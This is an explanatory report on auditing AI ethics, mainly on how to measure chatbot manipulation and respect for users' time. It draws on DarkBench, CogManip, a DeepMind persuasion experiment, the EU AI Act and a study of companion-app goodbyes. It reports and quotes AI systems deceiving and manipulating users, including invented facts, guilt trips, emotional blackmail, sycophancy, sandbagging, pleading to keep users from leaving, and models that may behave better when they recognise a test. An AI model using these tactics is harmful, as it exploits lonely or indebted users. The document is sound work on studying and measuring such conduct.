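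One of their indicators for autonomy is "Does the system encourage the user to make decisions?" For their main case, a robot that searches for radiological hazards, their best answer is that the software gives the operator all the relevant information, doesn't push any of the options it suggests, and makes it just as easy to choose something else. An auditor could ask nearly the same question about a chatbot that gives debt advice.

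Their second case is a program that swaps faces in pictures, and comparing it with the robot convinced them that the model has to be adapted to each use. In a thought experiment, the robot detects only 50% of people of colour but 95% of other people. Martin and colleagues argue that this failure should give the robot a poor grade for justice as a whole, since a person it misses may die. If the face-swapping program produced worse pictures for some skin tones, they think other indicators could reasonably raise the grade, provided the label disclosed the problem. They also note that people need different things from the same system. The robot's operator has to understand how it reaches its results, while a civilian in the danger zone mainly needs to know what it is for. Their approach therefore brings back into the grades some of the context that the 2020 group wanted to keep out. That seems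 right for a companion chatbot, whose users range from the curious to the desperate.

### The measurement approach

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers testing generative AI often go straight from a broad idea to a test, so nobody can say exactly what the test measures. For example, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two widely used benchmarks for stereotyping, give only a high-level definition of a stereotype. The crowdworkers who helped to build them had to work out the details themselves, and may have disagreed about whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

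A framework with four levels, adapted from Adcock and Collier (2001), connects a value to something an auditor can observe. The background concept is everything people mean by a term. The systematized concept is an explicit definition, which includes the observable signs to look for and how they combine. The instruments are the tools that produce numbers, such as labelling guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules. The measurements are those numbers.

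Wallach and colleagues use text that demeans social groups as an example. The background concept covers every group and every way of demeaning it. To narrow it, the testers might choose women, people over 40 and people with disabilities, and then search the research literature for typical patterns, such as equating a group with animals, objects or a disease. Each pattern becomes an indicator, measured by how many times it occurs in an output, and the sum of these counts is the extent of demeaning text. The testers build an instrument only after defining the indicators. They have to choose who will label the outputs, for instance linguists, members of the groups or crowdworkers. They also have to write guidelines with examples and counterexamples, run pilot studies, and decide which outputs to sample, since the sample determines how far the result generalises.

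The main benefit of separating the definition from the instrument is that people can dispute one without disputing the other. A reader with a disability might object that the list of patterns omits calling disabled people "inspirational". That is a fault in the definition, and even perfect counting would not fix it. A programmer might find a bug that leaves one pattern out of the sum, which is a fault in the instrument and can be fixed without changing the definition. Users, policymakers and members of the affected groups can debate the definition without reading any code, but in practice they cannot if it exists only inside a classifier. The separation is not absolute, because a definition that requires too many resources to apply may have to change.

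### What each approach catches

The table sets the two approaches side by side, using the promise about honesty.

| Step | VCIO | Wallach and colleagues | The chatbot's honesty about being software |
|---|---|---|---|
| The broad idea | Value | Background concept | Honesty |
| What it means here | Criterion | Systematized concept | Nobody who sincerely asks comes away believing that the chatbot is a person |
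| The sign to look for | Indicator | Indicator, within the systematized concept | The reply to a sincere question about whether the chatbot is human |
| How to read the sign | No level of its own | Instrument | Test questions and a guide for labelling the replies |
| The result | Observable | Measurement | 188 clear answers in 200 test conversations (invented figures) |

The empty step in the VCIO column is its main weakness. If the chatbot replies, "I'm here for you, and that's what matters," one assessor may label this a clear answer and another an evasion, and VCIO has no obvious place for their disagreement. In the other framework, the disagreement is clearly a problem with the instrument, and testers must look for such problems before they use the numbers. They must also gather evidence that the numbers reflect the concept, and the framework supplies validity tests for this.

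The measurement approach produces a quantity, such as 188 out of 200, but doesn't establish whether that is good enough, whereas anyone who writes observables for the German VCIO model has to rank the possible results in advance. The measurement approach also handles one concept at a time. Testers who had defined water quality as drinking water quality could measure phosphate flawlessly but would hear from fishers only if someone thought to invite them. In VCIO, dealing with conflicts between different groups' concerns is a normal part of the work. An auditor can use VCIO to decide what to look for and what would count as a good result, and the measurement framework to build and test the instrument.

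### The objection that ethics has no answer key

LaCroix and Luccioni (2022), in *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics*, argue that no benchmark can measure whether an AI system is ethical. Such a benchmark would need correct answers to score against, which requires that moral facts exist and that people can discover them. Philosophers disagree about both. Some hold that moral claims express attitudes and are neither true nor false, and others that all such claims are false because no objective moral values exist. Without trying to prove these views correct, LaCroix and Luccioni argue that researchers who build a moral benchmark have taken a side in the dispute, usually without noticing.

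Their main example is the Moral Machine, an online game that asked people around the world whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident. A tester could score a car's software by how often it matches the majority's choices, but the score would measure agreement with what certain people say they would do, not what the car ought to do. Moral dilemmas are an especially poor source of correct answers because philosophers design them to have none, in order to show where moral theories and intuitions conflict.

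LaCroix and Luccioni also argue that no set of examples can cover the endless rare situations in the real world, and that in ethics the rare ones may do the most damage. This argument would hold even if moral facts existed. It is weaker against audits than against a general benchmark of ethics. A driving test doesn't cover every road either, but it is still useful if nobody mistakes it for proof that the driver will never crash. The argument does raise a fair concern about sampling, though. Conversations with a user in acute crisis may be so rare that a random sample of 200 contains none, so an auditor has to test for them deliberately.

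The usual reply is that an audit can test whether a system conforms to values somebody has stated, without determining the right answers to ethical questions. Hallensleben (2023) contrasts explicit ethical rules, such as one that ranks a child's life above an old person's, with a standardised description such as "Privacy A, Transparency D". The AI Ethics Impact Group likewise says that its framework describes systems and leaves regulators and users to judge what is acceptable. The critics' position is similar. They recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because values always belong to somebody and using the word leads people to ask whose they are. The journal version of their paper (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) keeps that recommendation.

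The reply works, but it limits what an auditor can report. The auditor can say that the chatbot kept the company's promise about honesty in 188 of 200 conversations, but not that the chatbot is ethical. A perfect score means little if the promise was weak. The auditor also cannot use scores to rank two chatbots that conform to different values.

A description is also less neutral than the reply suggests. A label that gave lakes an A for low phosphate would already favour the people who drink the water. *Ethical governance of artificial intelligence for defence* (Blanchard, Thomas and Taddeo, 2024) argues that changing the metrics for compliance with a principle also changes the ethical outcome, and that purely quantitative metrics are likely to produce superficial compliance. If the auditor counted only explicit statements that the chatbot is software, the company could attach one to every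 message and still let the chatbot talk about having had a childhood.

### Writing an indicator

An auditor should write down who chose the definition. For the chatbot's honesty, the record might state that the company wrote the promise, that the auditor excluded role play, and that six users (an invented number) read the definition and objected to one part. Readers can then judge whether the people with most to lose had a say. It is best to consult these people while the definition is still in plain language, and to record any criterion that was left out, such as the fishers' in the lake example.

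Before testing, the auditor should also state which findings would count against the chatbot and which would count against the indicator. A claim to be human counts against the chatbot, and so does an evasive answer if the labelling guide defines it as a failure. It would count against the indicator if interviews showed that many users believe they are talking to a person and never think to ask, because a chatbot could then answer every test question perfectly while users were still deceived in the way the promise was meant to prevent. If the auditor cannot think of any finding that would discredit the indicator, the definition is probably still too vague to use.

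Finally, the auditor should say who can observe the sign. Anyone with an account can ask the chatbot whether it is human, so a journalist or a rival could repeat that test. Its answers to real users are visible only in the company's logs, and only those users know what they believe. An indicator that depends on the logs may still be the better one, but the auditor should then name the person who supplied them and state whether the auditor or the company picked the sample.

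## Measuring manipulation

In an invented example, a user of a companion chatbot has fallen behind on rent and asks whether to cancel the subscription. The chatbot replies that it would miss their talks and that most people who cancel feel lonelier within a week. It made up the claim about loneliness, since nobody has studied how people feel after they cancel. Many readers would call this reply manipulative, but they could give different reasons, and an auditor would look for different evidence depending on the reason.

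### Definitions and the evidence they need

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence. The manipulator intentionally and covertly steers a decision by exploiting a weakness in how the other person decides. To apply this definition, an auditor has to find out what users notice. The simplest way is to ask them, but *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) points out that people can be wrong about how a system works. Asking people whether a system changed their behaviour can also prompt them to say yes.

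The subscriber can't tell that the chatbot made up the claim about loneliness, but can see the appeal to guilt. In *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023) give guilt trips as the classic problem for the definition, because people recognize them and still give in. They regard covertness as a good proxy for manipulation, though one that sometimes fails. It might fail often for a chatbot that people use for company.

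Klenk (2022) defines manipulation as careless influence. A manipulator uses whatever works, without caring whether it helps the other person see good reasons. Evidence of this carelessness is mostly in a company's records. Suppose a chatbot company tested ten replies to people who wanted to cancel, kept the one that saved the most subscriptions and never checked whether it was true. Records of this would be evidence of manipulation even if no user had complained.

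Noggle, who surveys the ethics of manipulation in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, holds that manipulation induces a faulty mental state, such as a false belief or an emotion out of proportion to its cause. On this account, the auditor would interview the subscriber after the conversation. The auditor could fairly easily establish that she now holds a false belief about people who cancel, but would find it harder to establish that she feels too guilty, because somebody has to decide how much guilt towards an app is reasonable.

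Carroll and colleagues describe four axes on which definitions of manipulation differ, without settling on one definition. They also review how researchers might measure each axis. The table shows how the axes apply to the subscriber.

| Axis | Meaning | Possible evidence | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive | Influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training | Whether the developer rewarded the model for renewals or for users' approval | A system may not act on an incentive |
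| Intent | The system reasons or plans about how its behaviour will affect an objective | Whether the pleading stops when it no longer affects renewals | Researchers have no agreed test |
| Covertness | The person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them | Interviews with users | People misjudge what influenced them |
| Harm | The person would have been better off without the system's action | The finances of similar users who got a neutral answer | People also change for other reasons |

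An auditor can examine a system's incentives without involving users. One tool is a causal influence diagram, which has a node for each decision the system makes, each relevant fact about the world and each reward. The system has an incentive to control something if a path runs from its decisions, through that thing, to its reward. If the developer had trained the model to maximise renewals, a path would run from the reply, through the user's guilt, to the renewal and the reward. That path would not exist if the developer had rewarded only accurate answers, but the model might still plead with users, because models also learn manipulative behaviour by imitating human text. An auditor can therefore use the diagram to decide where to look for manipulation, but someone still has to read the replies to check whether it occurs.

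### Telling manipulation from persuasion

A chatbot may try to change a user's mind without manipulating them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind study, treats manipulation as one kind of persuasion and contrasts it with rational persuasion. A rational persuader is open about the goal and offers relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence, so the attempt succeeds only if the evidence survives the other person's scrutiny. A manipulator gets around that scrutiny, for instance by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. Deception, or deliberately causing a false belief, is a form of manipulation. Coercion is different because it removes the person's options.

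The chatbot could have argued honestly for keeping the subscription by telling the subscriber that she had used the app on 25 evenings that month, that the free version lacks the feature she uses most, and that the company earns money if she stays. That reply might have kept her just as effectively, so an auditor who counted only cancellations could not tell the two replies apart.

Emotional language alone doesn't distinguish manipulation from legitimate persuasion. A chatbot that tells a user with chest pain to call an ambulance frightens the user for a good reason. In the DeepMind study, an "appeal to fear" counts as manipulative only if it exaggerates or invents a danger. To label such a reply, a person or a judge model needs information about how large the danger is. A labelling guide for debt or health advice therefore needs facts about those subjects, not just a list of suspicious phrases.

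Akbulut and colleagues also separate two kinds of harm. A manipulator does process harm by trying to bypass a person's capacity to reason, which wrongs the person even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs when the attempt succeeds and leaves the person worse off. If the subscriber cancels despite the guilt trip, the chatbot has done her only process harm.

### The legal test in the European Union

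The EU's AI Act has prohibited some manipulative AI since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* (2025) divide the prohibition in Article 5(1)(a) into four conditions, all of which a case has to meet:

1. Somebody places the AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
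3. The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision that those people would not otherwise have made.
4. The distorted behaviour causes significant harm to somebody, or is reasonably likely to.

A plausible causal link must also connect the technique, the distortion and the harm.

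Despite the word "purposefully", the guidelines cover systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback, even if nobody intended the manipulation. A system falls outside the prohibition if the behaviour is merely incidental and the provider has taken appropriate steps against likely significant harms. Lawful persuasion is also outside the prohibition. According to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), the guidelines describe this as presenting arguments in a way that appeals to reason and emotions but explains the system's objectives and how it works.

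The fourth condition excludes most of what an ethics auditor would object to. The made-up claim about loneliness is probably a deceptive technique, and it may well change the subscriber's decision, but one more month's fee is unlikely to count as significant harm. The Commission considers factors including the severity of the harm, the number of people affected, their vulnerability, whether the harm can be reversed and how small effects add up. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) illustrates the last factor with platforms that keep people online against their wishes. The time lost on any one day may only mean that the laundry doesn't get done, but over a lifetime it can amount to years. The guidelines' own example of serious psychological harm is a companion app that makes users emotionally dependent, which can lead to suicidal behaviour.

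Article 5(1)(b) separately prohibits exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, which might include being unable to pay the rent. This prohibition also requires significant harm. Consumer law applies alongside both prohibitions and doesn't require significant harm, so a reply that is lawful under Article 5 may still be an unfair commercial practice.

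Companies that break the prohibitions risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* reports that authorities had announced no enforcement action about a year after the prohibitions took effect. Auditors therefore had the guidelines but no decided cases to work from.

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code for the developers of the underlying models, including the firm from which the chatbot company rents its model. Developers who sign it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; offensive cyber capabilities; and harmful manipulation. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) adds that, for each risk they identify, signatories must write scenarios of how it could arise in the real world.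 According to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, the signatories' taskforce was still discussing what a realistic manipulation scenario looks like at its third meeting.

An auditor can ask the developer for its assessment, but that assessment will describe the model as it was before the chatbot company added its own instructions. An auditor shouldn't adopt Article 5 as the definition of manipulation, because a company whose chatbot guilt-trips users could then pass by showing that each user lost only a few euros.

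### Counting manipulative replies

One way to measure manipulation is by a system's propensity for it, meaning how often its replies contain manipulation, whatever the effect. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) was a first attempt to do this systematically for chatbots. It uses the idea of dark patterns from research on websites, where the term covers designs that steer people against their own wishes, such as a pre-ticked box.

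They described six patterns, wrote prompts by hand to draw out each one, and used language models to generate more in the same style. They checked the results and reworded some, which gave them 660 prompts. Each of 14 models answered every prompt once, producing 9,240 short conversations. Three judge models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o) then labelled every conversation.

| Category | What the judge models looked for | Average share of conversations |
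|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | A summary or rewording that changes the meaning of the user's text | 79% |
| User retention | Attempts to create a sense of friendship, especially by misrepresenting what the chatbot is | 77% |
| Harmful generation | Harmful content, such as misinformation or advice on crime | 55% |
| Anthropomorphism | Suggestions that the chatbot is a person or has feelings | 35% |
| Brand bias | Favouring the developer's own products | 29% |
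| Sycophancy | Even slight dishonesty that reinforces the user's views | 13% |

The average over all categories was 48%, and individual models ranged from 30% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 61% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Kran and colleagues wrote the prompts to provoke manipulation, so these figures don't estimate how often the models manipulate people in everyday use. They are more useful for comparing models given the same prompts, although the Gemini judge was more lenient than the other two judge models towards Gemini models on brand bias. Developers have since replaced all 14 models.

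#### Whether harmful generation belongs

Kran and colleagues give good reasons for testing harmful output, but not for counting it as manipulation. They argue that it poses a direct risk to users, has no potential benefit and is undesirable everywhere, and that older lists of dark patterns, which were drawn up for websites and apps, don't explicitly address it. A user who asks how to pick a neighbour's lock and gets a correct answer has received what he wanted. The answer may harm the neighbour, but the chatbot has not hidden anything from the user, bypassed his reasoning or given him a false belief.

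Including harmful generation as a category changes how models compare. With all six categories, GPT-4o averages 55% and Claude 3 Opus 33%, mainly because GPT-4o produced harmful content in 80% of the relevant conversations and Claude 3 Opus in 15%. Without harmful generation, the averages are about 50% and 37%, and the gap shrinks from roughly 21 percentage points to 12. Much of the apparent difference in manipulation therefore came from how often each model refused harmful requests.

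Two other categories are hard to apply to a companion chatbot. Friendship is what the company sells, so almost any such product would score badly on user retention, even one that never deceives anyone. An auditor would have to narrow the category to friendliness that relies on a falsehood, such as a claim to have been lonely all day. Sneaking, the most common pattern, may often be simple error. A bad summary changes the meaning of a text, but it does not necessarily manipulate the user.

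#### Newer models

There seems to be no published rerun of DarkBench on current models. The closest substitute is *CogManip* (Yue, Yan and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark with models from the first half of 2026. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2, in 1,000 invented situations covering emotional support, purchases, life planning, civic questions and decisions where the rules are unclear. In each situation, GPT-4o played a user with a given personality and weaknesses and talked to the tested model for four turns. GPT-4o also scored each conversation from 0 to 10 on 15 manipulation strategies.

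The scores can therefore add up to 150. Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Qwen3.6-Plus and DeepSeek-V3.2 averaged more than 30, significantly above the other nine models. Those four are among the more capable models tested, but so is GPT-5.4, which scored lower, so high capability evidently doesn't always lead to a high manipulation score. Crude tactics were rare. Flat denial of facts and doubling down on a falsehood never occurred in 13,000 conversations. Flattering feedback was among the most frequent strategies.

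The results also depend on what the model has been told to do. Yue and colleagues gave DeepSeek-V3.2 extra instructions to pursue a particular outcome, such as keeping the conversation going or making the user more dependent. Its average score for fostering dependency rose by 0.70 and its score for emotional blackmail by 0.36. When they told it to be objective and respect the user's autonomy, the two scores fell by 1.41 and 1.03. With GPT-5.4, neither kind of instruction made much difference to how well the simulated user resisted. An auditor should therefore test the chatbot with the company's real instructions in place, because a score for the model without them could be too high or too low.

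CogManip's total score has a similar weakness to the DarkBench average. "Strategic sandbagging", one of the most frequent strategies, was associated with slightly more resistance from the simulated user. It also became more common when the researchers told DeepSeek-V3.2 to behave well, an increase they suggest may reflect cautious wording. If so, the total counts careful hedging together with emotional blackmail, and an auditor would learn more from the separate scores.

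### Measuring effects on people

The efficacy of an interaction is how much it changes what people believe or do. Measuring it requires human participants, because counting replies doesn't show whether anybody changes their mind. In March 2026, Akbulut and colleagues published the largest experiment designed for this purpose. They recruited 10,101 people in the United Kingdom, the United States and India through crowd-working platforms and tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

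Each participant dealt with one of three subjects. In public policy, participants considered a proposal under debate in their country, such as a reform of farm subsidies in India. In finance, they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. Everyone first marked a position on a scale from 0 to 100.

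About a third of the participants then read information cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the subject for at least five exchanges with a model that the researchers had secretly instructed to promote one side. Under explicit steering, they told the model to use specific manipulative cues, such as guilt or false urgency. Under non-explicit steering, they gave it the same kind of covert goal but told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

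Afterwards the participants marked their position again. The researchers recorded a strengthened belief if someone who was neutral or already leaned towards the promoted side moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale. They recorded a flipped belief if someone crossed the midpoint to the promoted side. Participants could also make a commitment, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser, and could use part of their bonus payment to donate to a campaign group, back their investment plan or buy a trial of the supplement. The researchers disclosed at the end that the groups, funds and supplements were fictitious.

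#### What changed

Akbulut and colleagues report each effect as an odds ratio, which compares the odds of an outcome after a conversation with the odds after reading the cards. A ratio of 1 would mean that the odds were the same in both groups. In finance, 316 people under explicit steering strengthened their belief and 328 did not, so the odds were 0.96. Among the card readers, 99 did and 489 did not, so the odds were 0.20. The odds ratio was therefore 4.76. Under non-explicit steering, it was 3.53.

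The model also affected what people did with money. In finance, 62% of participants staked some of their bonus on their plan after explicit steering and 60% after non-explicit steering, compared with 52% after reading the cards. In public policy, donations did not differ significantly between the three groups.

In health, non-explicit steering was less effective than the cards at strengthening beliefs (odds ratio 0.73). Participants found the model more repetitive and less knowledgeable on health than on the other topics, possibly because its safeguards made it cautious about medical questions. The health cards were also unusually persuasive. They contained what looked like reviews by people who had tried the supplements, while the finance cards summarised analysts' opinions. An odds ratio depends as much on the comparison as on the model, so a company could make its chatbot look harmless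 by comparing it with very persuasive leaflets.

Results also varied by location. Of 24 comparisons between India and one of the other two countries, 22 showed a significant difference, so a result from British participants is weak evidence about Indian users. The study did not cover companionship, which Akbulut and colleagues name as a subject for later work, so none of its figures can replace a test of the companion chatbot.

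#### What the measure of efficacy includes

The researchers call their measure persuasive efficacy because it counts every change of mind, including those that followed from good arguments. Some participants in the finance part of the study may have moved towards the risky fund because the model explained risk clearly. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that conversation let people explore the technical details more deeply than cards did.

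The comparison with cards can't separate these possibilities, since participants talked with the model but read the cards. To isolate manipulation, the researchers would have needed another group who talked to a model that argued for the same side, stated its aim openly and used only sound reasons. The effect of manipulation would then be the covert model's effect minus the honest model's. Non-explicit steering comes fairly close to this honest condition, since the model was instructed not to deceive, but it still concealed its goal and sometimes used manipulative cues.

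### How propensity and efficacy differ

A judge model also labelled every reply in the public policy experiment for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, pressure to conform, and "othering", which means blaming or disparaging an outside group. At least one cue appeared in 30.3% of replies under explicit steering and in 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so the tested model used manipulative cues even without being asked to. The exact percentages are less certain. The judge model agreed with experts in about 95% of clear cases, but with lay labellers in only 57% of a set of mostly difficult cases, so an auditor who used it would have to correct for its errors.

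Explicit steering made the model manipulate more than three times as often as non-explicit steering, but it did not consistently change more minds. In public policy, the two kinds of steering did not differ significantly on any outcome. Across the three subjects, eight outcomes depended significantly on which group people were in, and explicit and non-explicit steering had much the same effect on five of them. Explicit steering was better at strengthening beliefs in finance and flipping them in health.

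Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity doesn't reliably predict efficacy and that evaluators should measure both. The advice is sound, but the experiment doesn't show that the cues had no effect. In all 12 combinations of subject and outcome, the estimate for explicit steering was at least as high as the one for non-explicit steering, as one would expect if the cues had a small effect. In public policy, about 49% of those who could flip did so under explicit steering and 46% under non-explicit steering, compared with 31% of card readers. By the usual statistical conventions, researchers would need roughly 3,400 people in each group to reliably detect a true difference of three or four percentage points, but the study had about 500. Nobody counted cues in the finance and health conversations, so the direct comparison of propensity with efficacy is based only on public policy.

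The researchers also looked at individual cues and found that participants were less likely to move towards the model's side if the model had appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely if it had disparaged an outside group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These correlations are exploratory. The researchers tested many pairs of cues and outcomes without correcting for multiple testing, so a few will look significant by chance. Cause and effect may also run the other way. A model might appeal to guilt because a participant is already resisting, and guilt would then correlate with failure without causing it. The results therefore don't establish that guilt trips backfire, or that they are harmless.

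#### Simulated users

Experiments with thousands of people are expensive, but a language model can play the user instead. Yue and colleagues did this and found that the simulated user resisted less when the total manipulation score was higher, with a correlation of about -0.89 across 65 averages, one for each model and type of situation. Of the individual strategies, emotional blackmail had the strongest correlation with resistance, at -0.81.

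The DeepMind study found no such consistent pattern in people, and appeals to guilt, which resemble emotional blackmail, showed the opposite relationship. The two studies used different models, situations and measures, so the difference in results doesn't prove that simulated users are inaccurate. But GPT-4o both played the user and judged the conversations, so the correlation may partly reflect its bias towards treating manipulation as effective. Akbulut and colleagues also generated conversations with simulated participants, and the share of replies with manipulative cues was 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people. Simulated users can help an auditor find out what a chatbot is capable of writing, but they are poor evidence of how often it writes manipulative replies to customers, and even weaker evidence of how customers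 respond.

#### What users notice

Relying on users to report manipulation instead may miss much of it. Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2026), in *AI Watchdog*, tested a tool that warns people about manipulation while they chat. Their 150 participants planned a trip and researched a work presentation with an AI system whose replies contained scripted dark patterns, five of the six from DarkBench. Participants could flag replies that seemed manipulative, but 80% never flagged a manipulative one.

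Without warnings, participants followed 71.7% of the recommendations that contained dark patterns. Sycophancy was the hardest pattern to spot (participants flagged 4.0% of cases) and had the highest compliance (77.0%). A brief warning at the moment of manipulation reduced overall compliance to 53.7%, but participants did not flag more replies or report more awareness afterwards, so resisting manipulation appears to be separate from noticing it.

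Compliance in this experiment, like efficacy in the DeepMind study, includes the effect of honest influence, because no group received the same recommendations without the dark patterns. The low rate of flagging is easier to interpret, and it is a problem for any audit that relies on complaints. If the chatbot company reports that only three users accused its product of manipulation in a year (an invented figure), the auditor learns very little about how often the product manipulates users.

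### When the auditor can afford only one

If the auditor of the companion chatbot can afford to measure only one of the two, it should be propensity, partly because it costs less. With 400 test conversations and a true rate of around 10%, the sampling margin of error is about three percentage points. An experiment on people would need thousands of participants to isolate the part of the effect due to manipulation, and it could not ethically expose lonely or indebted people to the pressure that worries the auditor most.

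Checking replies for manipulative tactics also gives a result that is easier to act on. If the chatbot invents facts about people who cancel, the company can find those replies and change the chatbot's instructions. From an odds ratio of 1.4 for renewals, the company couldn't tell whether its product was manipulative or just good. A guilt trip wrongs the user even when it fails, so the auditor can report it without proving that it worked.

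The main argument against this choice is that a count can miss the influence that matters. A chatbot might change many minds with a few well-placed falsehoods and no recognisable cue. The auditor should therefore have someone check the chatbot's factual claims as well as its tone, at least in conversations about money and health. The conversations should run over many turns in the real app. Ordinary requests and deliberately provocative ones need separate rates, since only the ordinary ones are evidence about daily use, and even those may make a model that recognises tests look better than it is. Each behaviour should also have its own rate. The company learns more from a report that the chatbot invented a fact in 12 of 400 conversations and appealed to guilt in 31 (hypothetical figures) than from a single manipulation score of 11%.

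Such a report can't show that users believed the falsehoods or lost money. When the question is how a system affects users, as it is under Article 5, efficacy has to be measured first. The guidelines don't require the effect to have happened already, but they do require enough evidence that the system can distort people's decisions and that significant harm is reasonably likely. Efficacy also has to be measured first for a system built to change people's minds, such as a campaign chatbot, because its operator will readily admit that it tries to persuade, and the dispute will be about how far it succeeds.

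Before paying for an experiment, the auditor should ask whether the company has already run one. A subscription business may well have tried different replies on customers who wanted to cancel and recorded how many stayed. If one reply contained the made-up claim about loneliness and another gave a plain answer, the difference in how many stayed measures the claim's effect on real customers.

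## Measuring respect for human rhythms

Respect for human rhythms has no settled meaning in AI ethics, so an auditor has to define it before measuring it. The phrase suggests that a system should fit the times when people sleep, work, rest and see each other. Neither the eleven principles in the review by Rismani and colleagues nor the eight schemes compared earlier define such a property, and the closest ideas protect different things.

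Since 2017, French labour law has required larger employers to negotiate with staff over a right to disconnect, which protects rest and holidays from the employer. The Montréal Declaration of 2018, a set of AI principles from the Université de Montréal, holds that AI should not add to "a sense of being harassed by one's digital environment". In December 2023 the European Parliament called for a digital "right not to be disturbed", with attention-seeking features switched off by default. HumaneBench is meant to protect users' attention. A chatbot that sends no notifications but keeps its user talking until two in the morning would not disturb the user, but it would still take up a lot of their attention.

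These ideas also leave open who sets the standard. Suppose a student is enjoying a conversation at 2 a.m. and has an exam at nine. The chatbot does nothing wrong by carrying on if the standard is the student's own choice, but it should at least mention sleep if the standard is the student's well-being. The first standard is easier to audit, because the auditor can tell what users want from their words and settings, but it gives the least protection to people who no longer control their chatbot use. The auditor should state which standard applies, since the choice can determine whether a transcript passes.

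Under either reading, the property has parts that an auditor can observe.

| Part | Observable sign | Source of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping | The reply when a user says goodbye, cancels or deletes data | The user's own words |
| Session length and breaks | How long sessions last, and whether the chatbot suggests a pause | A law, the company's policy or the user's plans |
| Night use and notifications | When sessions take place and when unprompted messages arrive | The user's sleeping hours |
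| Interruptions | Messages that arrive while the user is busy with something else | The user's settings |
| Pace of work | How fast the system hands out tasks or demands answers | Labour law or an agreement with staff |

### When a user tries to stop

The most direct evidence concerns goodbyes. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots by searching real conversations for 60 parting expressions, such as "gtg" for "got to go". At least one appeared in 23.2% of conversations with Cleverbot, an early chatbot, 11.5% of those with the well-being app Flourish, and 11.8% of those from an earlier experiment with a companion chatbot. The share rose with the number of messages and exceeded half among the most engaged users. An indicator based on goodbyes therefore covers a minority of sessions,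 but many of the long ones.

The researchers then tested six companion apps in 200 conversations each. GPT-4o played the user for four exchanges, then the researchers sent a ready-made goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and recorded the reply. Two people labelled every reply and agreed almost perfectly. The abstract describes these as "real farewells", but they were scripted messages from simulated users.

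PolyBuzz tried to keep the user from leaving in 59% of conversations, Talkie in 57%, Replika in 31%, Character.ai in 26.5%, Chai in 13.5% and Flourish in none. The widely quoted average of 37.4% excludes Flourish; including it lowers the average to 31.2%. Neither average shows how often real users get such replies, because both give every app equal weight, regardless of how many people use it.

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether the tactics work by having 1,161 American adults talk to a chatbot for 15 minutes and then send a goodbye. The chatbot answered with a neutral farewell or one of five manipulative replies, chosen at random, and participants could stay for up to ten more minutes.

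| Tactic | Example | Share of manipulative replies in the app test | Average time spent after the goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|
| Premature exit | "You're leaving already?" | 34.2% | 43 seconds |
| Emotional neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21.1% | 42 seconds |
| Pressure to respond | "I didn't even get an answer!" | 19.8% | 55 seconds |
| Fear of missing out | "I want to say one more thing" | 15.5% | 98 seconds |
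| Physical or coercive restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13.4% | 63 seconds |
| Ignoring the goodbye | The chatbot carries on as before | 3.2% | Not tested |
| Neutral farewell | "Goodbye and take care" | None | 16 seconds |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic. All five tactics in the experiment significantly increased the time people stayed, the messages they sent and the words they wrote. Engagement was up to 14 times higher, according to the abstract, but from a very low base. Participants sent 0.23 messages on average after a neutral farewell, compared with 3.6 after the hint that the chatbot had one more thing to say, and the largest gain in time was 82 seconds.

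That is too little to make anyone lose a night's sleep, and these participants were paid and said goodbye because the researchers told them to. The experiment is better evidence that people keep typing while trying to leave. In 250 conversations where participants wrote back after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters repeated that they wanted to go, and 43% answered politely. Curiosity and anger helped explain why people stayed, but enjoyment did not. A company that counts the extra messages as a sign of satisfaction is therefore misreading them.

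In one further experiment, the hint at one more thing kept people in the conversation as effectively after five minutes as after 15, so an auditor who looked only at long sessions would miss much of the problem. In another, people who read the same hint in a fictional conversation rated it as more manipulative than a neutral farewell, but were no more inclined to give up the app or warn others about it. The tactic would therefore produce few complaints, even though it kept people longest.

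The categories are open to dispute. The largest includes "You're leaving already?", which a friend might say. DarkBench's user-retention category has a similar problem. The auditor should report each tactic separately so that readers who find mild regret acceptable can exclude it. The labelling guide also needs exceptions. Asking whether to save a draft before the user leaves is useful, and a chatbot should not simply say goodbye when the user's "goodbye" suggests suicidal intent.

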